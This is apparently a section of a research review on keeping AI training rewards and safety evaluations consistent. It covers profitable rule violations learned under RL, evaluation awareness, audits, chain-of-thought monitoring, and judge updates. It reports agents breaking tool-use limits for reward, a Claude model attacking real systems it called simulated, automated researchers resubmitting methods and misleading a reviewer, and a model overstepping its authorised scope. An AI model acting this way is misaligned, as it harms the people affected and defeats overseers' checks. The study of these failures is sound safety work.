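A reward can measure useful work accurately and still encourage a model to break rules. Suppose the medicine assistant has to check a list of prescriptions and may consult a paid drug database no more than five times. Within that limit, it can complete at most 70 per cent of the work, which meets the minimum for the task. With nine consultations, it can complete everything. If the reward is proportional to the work done, with one point for the whole list, the assistant can earn 0.7 points within the limit and 1 point by exceeding it, because the reward correctly includes the extra checks but has no penalty for the extra consultations.

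Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built more than 800 tasks with conflicts of this kind, each of which had two properties. The model could complete the task within the rules, and some way of breaking the rules earned more than any way of keeping them. In symbols, the conflict is

V_c < V_s,

where V_c is the highest reward within the rules and V_s the highest reward outside them. Software checked both properties by carrying out example solutions. It also recorded every action, so Shen could count a "certified profitable violation" whenever a model broke a rule and earned more than V_c, or more than a proven upper limit on it. No language model had to judge whether the agent had misbehaved.

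Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One received only the task reward, and the other also lost one point if it broke any rule during the task. The task instructions always included the rules. The table gives results for tasks like the database example, where "full permission" means that the rules allowed the agent to make the additional requests.

| Measure | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
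|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, limited permission | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation, limited permission | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed, limited permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed, full permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who tested the models only with full permission would have seen an almost perfect agent and no violations of the limit. Under limited permission, the extra work would also have looked like progress unless someone checked how the agent had done it. The model with the penalty completed hardly more work under limited permission than the original, which suggests that much of the other model's gain came from breaking the limit. On other tasks, which rewarded reports of software repairs, training raised the reported score nearly to its maximum while actual repairs declined. Checking the work itself would have exposed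 the problem on the repair tasks but not on the database tasks.

The model learned to break the rules even when most of its training tasks contained no conflict. Shen compared training on conflicts alone with training on a mixture in which 25 per cent of the tasks contained a conflict. After equal amounts of training, profitable violations reached 81.3 per cent with conflicts alone and 18.8 per cent with the mixture. But after 128 updates, violations with the mixture had risen to 97.9 per cent. Someone who tested the model early in training could therefore have concluded that the ordinary tasks were keeping it within the rules.

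Breaking the rules stops being worthwhile when the penalty exceeds V_s − V_c. In the prescription example this difference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so a penalty of 0.2 would be too small and a penalty of one point is more than enough. This threshold applies to the best possible behaviour, which a real training run may not reach, as the remaining 8.3 per cent of violations show.

The penalty also improved behaviour on some tasks that were absent from training. On 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed while the agent worked, the model trained with the penalty finished the job without breaking a rule in 89.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model trained without it. Both models completed all the work. This is good evidence for giving reward and evaluation a shared standard, and even a shared check, when the check is software that the agent can't alter and that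 reads a complete record of actions. Safety rules about conversations seldom allow such a check. The result may not carry over to rules that nobody has anticipated, because the model was small and someone had to write down each limit before the software could enforce it.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because its prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests "evaluation awareness". Adding more test prompts may not fix the resulting gap in coverage, because the developer wants to measure behaviour in situations that the model does not recognise as tests.

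Suppose the medicine assistant recognises a share a of the test prompts and always answers those safely. On the rest, it gives harmful answers at the same rate, h, as it does with real users. The test then measures

(1 − a) × h.

If a is 0.2 and h is 10 per cent, the measured rate is 8 per cent. After more training the rate falls to 4 per cent. The assistant may have become safer, with h at 5 per cent and a unchanged, or it may have become better at spotting tests, with a at 0.6 and h still at 10 per cent. Both explanations give the same score, and a second judge that reads the same answers can't tell them apart.

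The error can also make a model look more dangerous. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident that Anthropic described in 2026, in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. A model may behave worse when it treats a situation as having no real consequences. Some test failures may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use, but a model that treats real use as a test can do real damage.

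A model could recognise evaluation inputs more easily if they closely resemble its training inputs. If most safety training uses short, obviously dangerous requests, the reward teaches the model to be careful with requests of that form. An evaluation full of similar requests will then show the model at its most careful. Khursheed and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues did not study evaluation awareness, but their experiments show that training can tie behaviour to features of a prompt as superficial as its format.

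A developer can look for the problem by testing the same request in several forms, including some that closely imitate real use, and comparing the failure rates. If the assistant refuses a dangerous request about doses in a typical benchmark prompt but answers it in a copied pharmacy record, averaging the two results hides the failure in the realistic case. The model's written reasoning may also mention a possible test, which gives a rough estimate of *a*. That estimate is probably too low, because a model can react to a feature of the prompt without mentioning it. Training the model not to mention tests would lower the estimate further without necessarily changing how the model behaves.

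## How developers share, separate and update the two signals

The evidence so far favours using the same rules in training and evaluation while keeping some judges and test prompts out of training. It is hard to know how far the large developers do this, because most public information comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Outsiders can seldom check what these reports say about training data or hidden tests.

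### One set of rules for both

Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's intended values and behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude towards it and also refers to it in testing. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was the first to criticise the constitution's rule that Claude must follow hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. According to *Section 4a*, a third party's summary, the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview includes a case study of how well that model adhered to the constitution.

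A model can object to a rule and still follow it, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment the model's stated beliefs were misleading about how it would behave. The case study therefore comes closer to testing the shared standard than the criticism does.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) says that deliberative alignment lets the models reason about the company's safety policies when they answer a risky prompt. The company also tested the models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities under a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of these areas. Because these tests measure what a model can do rather than whether it behaves as the safety policies require, a reward that matched the policies perfectly would still not cover this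 part of OpenAI's assessment.

A shared document also doesn't help with a rule that nobody has turned into a test. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. If the medicine assistant's rules have forty clauses and the evaluation has prompts for twenty-five of them, training and evaluation share a standard only for those twenty-five.

### Tests that stay out of training

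Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another third-party summary, describes the version for Mythos Preview. An investigator model places the tested model in a simulated situation. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions.

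Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, got the best audit scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic says it also widened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

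Other tests of the same model were less favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it responded harmlessly to single messages slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5 overall depends on which of these tests matters most.

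Anthropic does not seem to treat the audit as decisive. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It did not lower the estimate again after Opus 5.5 achieved record audit scores.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives the clearest account of how the company keeps its alignment tests apart from training. It separates two dangers. If a model trains on examples from a test, the test becomes unreliable. If the training environments merely resemble the test, the results become somewhat less predictive of behaviour in new circumstances. On the first danger, Anthropic says it used no data or scenarios from its alignment testing in training. The public datasets it used for testing all contained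 canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that developers can search for to find and exclude copies. This protection is good but incomplete, because the search misses any copy that has lost its string.

Anthropic says it guarded against the second danger by building no close imitations of the public tests for training, and by having the investigator write several new prompts in each run. It did train on separate model-generated data about sycophancy and similar behaviours, but not on data about the most serious kinds of sabotage, such as sabotaging research. A low sycophancy score therefore partly shows that the training worked, while a low score for serious sabotage shows how the model behaves without training aimed at that behaviour.

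If the investigator invents new scenarios for every model, though, no two models get quite the same test, and part of the difference between their scores comes from the scenarios. Averaging over thousands of sessions reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference, such as an investigator that presses harder on a model that gives in more easily.

Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. In three exercises, the methods caught at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours. These tests are more useful than another comparison between judges, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each model and could check whether the audit found it. But the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

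Leaks can happen despite these precautions. Anthropic reran a set of benchmark problems after removing leaked answers, according to the changelog of the Opus 4.6 system card. Eight of the eleven answers remained correct, so up to three of the original successes may have depended on the leaks.

Open projects can disclose more about this division than companies do. Tülu 3, an open post-training project from 2024, split its benchmarks into a development suite that guided decisions during the project and an unseen suite for the final evaluation. Readers can compare the two sets of results to see how much of the improvement carried over to the unseen suite. The large laboratories don't disclose enough for such a comparison.

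### What outside testers add

Outside testers could supply some of the missing independence, but how much depends on the terms of their work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days. It worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR tested whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It states that its summary does not assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties, so its involvement is not evidence that anyone outside the company confirmed the audit.

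The alignment part of the Opus 4.6 card does list outside testing, by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Such groups bring their own scenarios and judgement, which another Claude model can't fully replace. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection is fair given the evidence on shared errors, but it would be stronger if someone scored the same audit conversations with judges from other companies and found a difference.

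### Reasoning reserved for monitoring

Developers can also keep a whole kind of evidence out of the reward, because optimising a signal used for monitoring can make it less informative. For example, a monitor can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, its written working, for signs of misbehaviour. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this text may contain information that the model's outputs do not show, including an intent to misbehave. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

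Not everyone follows this practice. The rewards in *SAVeR²* and the Qwen team's experiment covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Such rewards may improve the reasoning, but they give developers less reason to treat it as an independent check.

The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in some of the training of recent models, graders had read the chain of thought and their scores had fed into the reward. It also analysed whether this had damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the disclosure and mostly supports OpenAI's analysis. The review offers a useful outside view, although it drew on discussions with OpenAI staff and OpenAI chose what evidence to publish.

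Developers need to measure whether monitoring still works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. It reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the current scale does not appear to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI obtained these results on its own tests, some of which use private data.

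Anthropic says that it did not directly reward Opus 4.6 for reasoning that looked a certain way, but it describes how such rewards could have reached the model indirectly. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who wants to reserve a signal for evaluation therefore has to check what earlier models were rewarded for, as well as the current one.

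### Automated research aimed at alignment tests

All these precautions assume that optimising for a test makes its score less trustworthy. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Berkeley deliberately optimised for alignment tests and measured which gains carried over (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

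Three to five benchmarks per failure guided the search. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the original model's scores, but not the test questions. Another benchmark was kept hidden in files that the agents' user account could not open. Three capability tests were used to reject any method that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

For each guiding benchmark, the researchers computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

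share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model whose share of honest answers rises from 40 to 88 per cent has closed 80 per cent of the gap to 100. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these gap-closing percentages, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, 80, 80 and 5 per cent have an ordinary average of 55 per cent but a geometric mean of about 32 per cent.

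| Failure | Gap closed on the guiding tests (%) | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82 | A new dataset with other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79 | Tasks with software tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | An unfamiliar kind of attack |
| Social bias | 60 | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57 | Questions about a regulation left out of the search |
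| Power seeking | 41 | Other games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40 | Checking summaries for errors |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26 | Persistent users with false premises |

The top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Some hidden tests were more similar than others to the tests used to guide the search. The hidden power-seeking test, for example, used new games from a collection also used to guide the search, so it is weaker evidence than the tool-use test for prompt injection.

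Chen and colleagues then used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods, so those tests no longer gave an unbiased score for the chosen methods. For the final assessment they used Petri, an open tool in which one model invents adversarial conversations and a judge scores the worst behaviour in each. They had not used Petri's results to select any methods. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the conversations and judged them, so this test was independent of the selection but not of the Claude family whose agents had designed the methods.

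So optimising towards alignment tests can bring real improvement, at least under these conditions. The number of tests mattered, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. It probably also mattered that the agents used the benchmark scores to choose among training methods, between 44 and 221 for each failure, rather than to reward individual answers. That is closer to choosing among saved copies of a model than to running GRPO against a judge, and it gives the model far fewer opportunities to learn a judge's mistakes.

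Selection still inflates the guiding scores. The highest score among 150 equally good methods would be about 2.6 standard deviations of scoring noise above their true level, or about 5 percentage points if the standard deviation were 2 points. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer; some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

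Methods that scored well on the guiding tests did not always do well on Petri. When the researchers required more original methods, the new methods matched or beat the others on the guiding tests, but on Petri they did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

The capability check missed some side effects. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but these drops passed the check because it could only detect losses of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Its three tests also did not directly measure refusals of harmless requests, a problem the Qwen team found when it rewarded safety alone.

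Experienced human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception (82 per cent in the paper's main run), while the humans closed 20 per cent. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could try again many times, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at research.

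In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri scores guiding the search. After about 60 hours, the best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65 per cent is probably inflated because the search aimed at the same kind of score used in the comparison. Petri scores are more trustworthy in the main study, where Petri was a separate test.

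### A model that failed after training

Tests that a developer keeps separate from training are useful only if a bad result can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is what *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* calls restraint, and a test that only counted refusals could have missed it. The failure does not show what was wrong with the training. The reward might have favoured overreach, as in Shen's database tasks, or ignored it. Or the model might have behaved well in training and differently in the tests. Telling these explanations apart would require the training scores for similar behaviour. This time a warning before release was enough to stop the launch, unlike with GPT-4o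 in 2025.

### A record of one judge update

Companies change their tests and judges as well as their models, which can make old scores misleading. One remedy is to run the new test on old models. OpenAI did this with its monitorability tests, adding results for GPT-5.4 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking, GPT-5 thinking and o3 to system cards it had already published. For the older o1, it gives results only on the tests without tools, so any comparison that includes o1 must use only those tests.

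Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show why this is worthwhile. New evaluations showed that the model was too easily misused when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, and Opus 4.5 had the same weakness when given the same evaluations. Without the Opus 4.5 result, a reader might have thought the problem was new in Opus 4.6, when the older tests did not cover it.

Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant has to replace its evaluation judge because the supplier is withdrawing it. The developer has saved 1,000 answers to harmful requests from each of the spring and summer versions, and now wants to assess an autumn version. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge classifies as unsafe.

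| Version | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Summer | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Autumn | – | 4.5 |

With the same judge for both seasons, the rate fell from 7.5 per cent in summer to 4.5 per cent in autumn, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Comparing the autumn score with the published summer score of 4.0 per cent would instead suggest that the assistant had become slightly less safe.

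The developer also needs to know whether the new judge is better or merely stricter. Of the 1,000 summer answers, people need to read only those on which the judges disagree, because the rest can't affect which judge is right more often. Both judges flagged the same 35 answers, the old one flagged 5 others, and the new one flagged 40 others. People read these 45 disputed answers and find that 30 of the 40 flagged by the new judge are harmful, but only 1 of the 5 flagged by the old one. The new judge was right on 34 of the disputed answers and the old one on 11, so the new judge is better on this sample. To find harmful answers that both judges missed, people would also have to read some of the answers that neither flagged.

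The developer can then record the update.

| Item | What the developer does | What stays comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, test prompts and judge instructions | Freezes them word for word | All versions face the same test |
| Saved spring and summer answers | Scores them again with the new judge | Spring, summer and autumn |
| Published scores from the old judge | Keeps them, marked with that judge's version | Spring and summer with each other |
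| Release limit of 5 per cent | Reviews it against the human labels | Earlier passes do not carry over |
| Training judge | Leaves it unchanged during the update | Training rewards before and after |

The release limit is the hardest item. The summer version passed at 4.0 per cent, but if the 35 answers that both judges flagged were harmful, people would have found at least 66 harmful answers in 1,000, or 6.6 per cent. In that case, the old judge let through a version that broke the limit. Raising the limit so that the summer version still passes would make the record look consistent, but it would allow more harm than the developer intended.

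If the developer changes the training judge and the evaluation judge at the same time, a different score for the next version could come from the new reward, the new evaluation or both. The cause is easier to identify if the developer changes one judge and measures the effect before changing the other. Even when only the evaluation judge changes, the new one may share more errors with the training judge than the old one did, so the developer should re-estimate the correlation between the two judges' errors, in addition to running the checks that Lee and colleagues propose.

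A simple check is sometimes enough to justify replacing the model that grades a safety test. Chen and colleagues found the specially trained judge for a HarmBench-style test too slow for their purposes, so they replaced it with a stronger general model after verifying that the new model reproduced the original grading. The new scores are comparable with the old ones to the extent that the two judges agree, but any mistakes the judges share remain in the new scores.

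Saved answers are less useful for an audit in which another model, the investigator, plays the user. If only the judge changes, the developer can rescore the saved conversations. If the investigator changes too, it will ask questions that the spring version was never asked. The developer then has to keep the spring version running and audit it again, or accept that its old score came from a different test.
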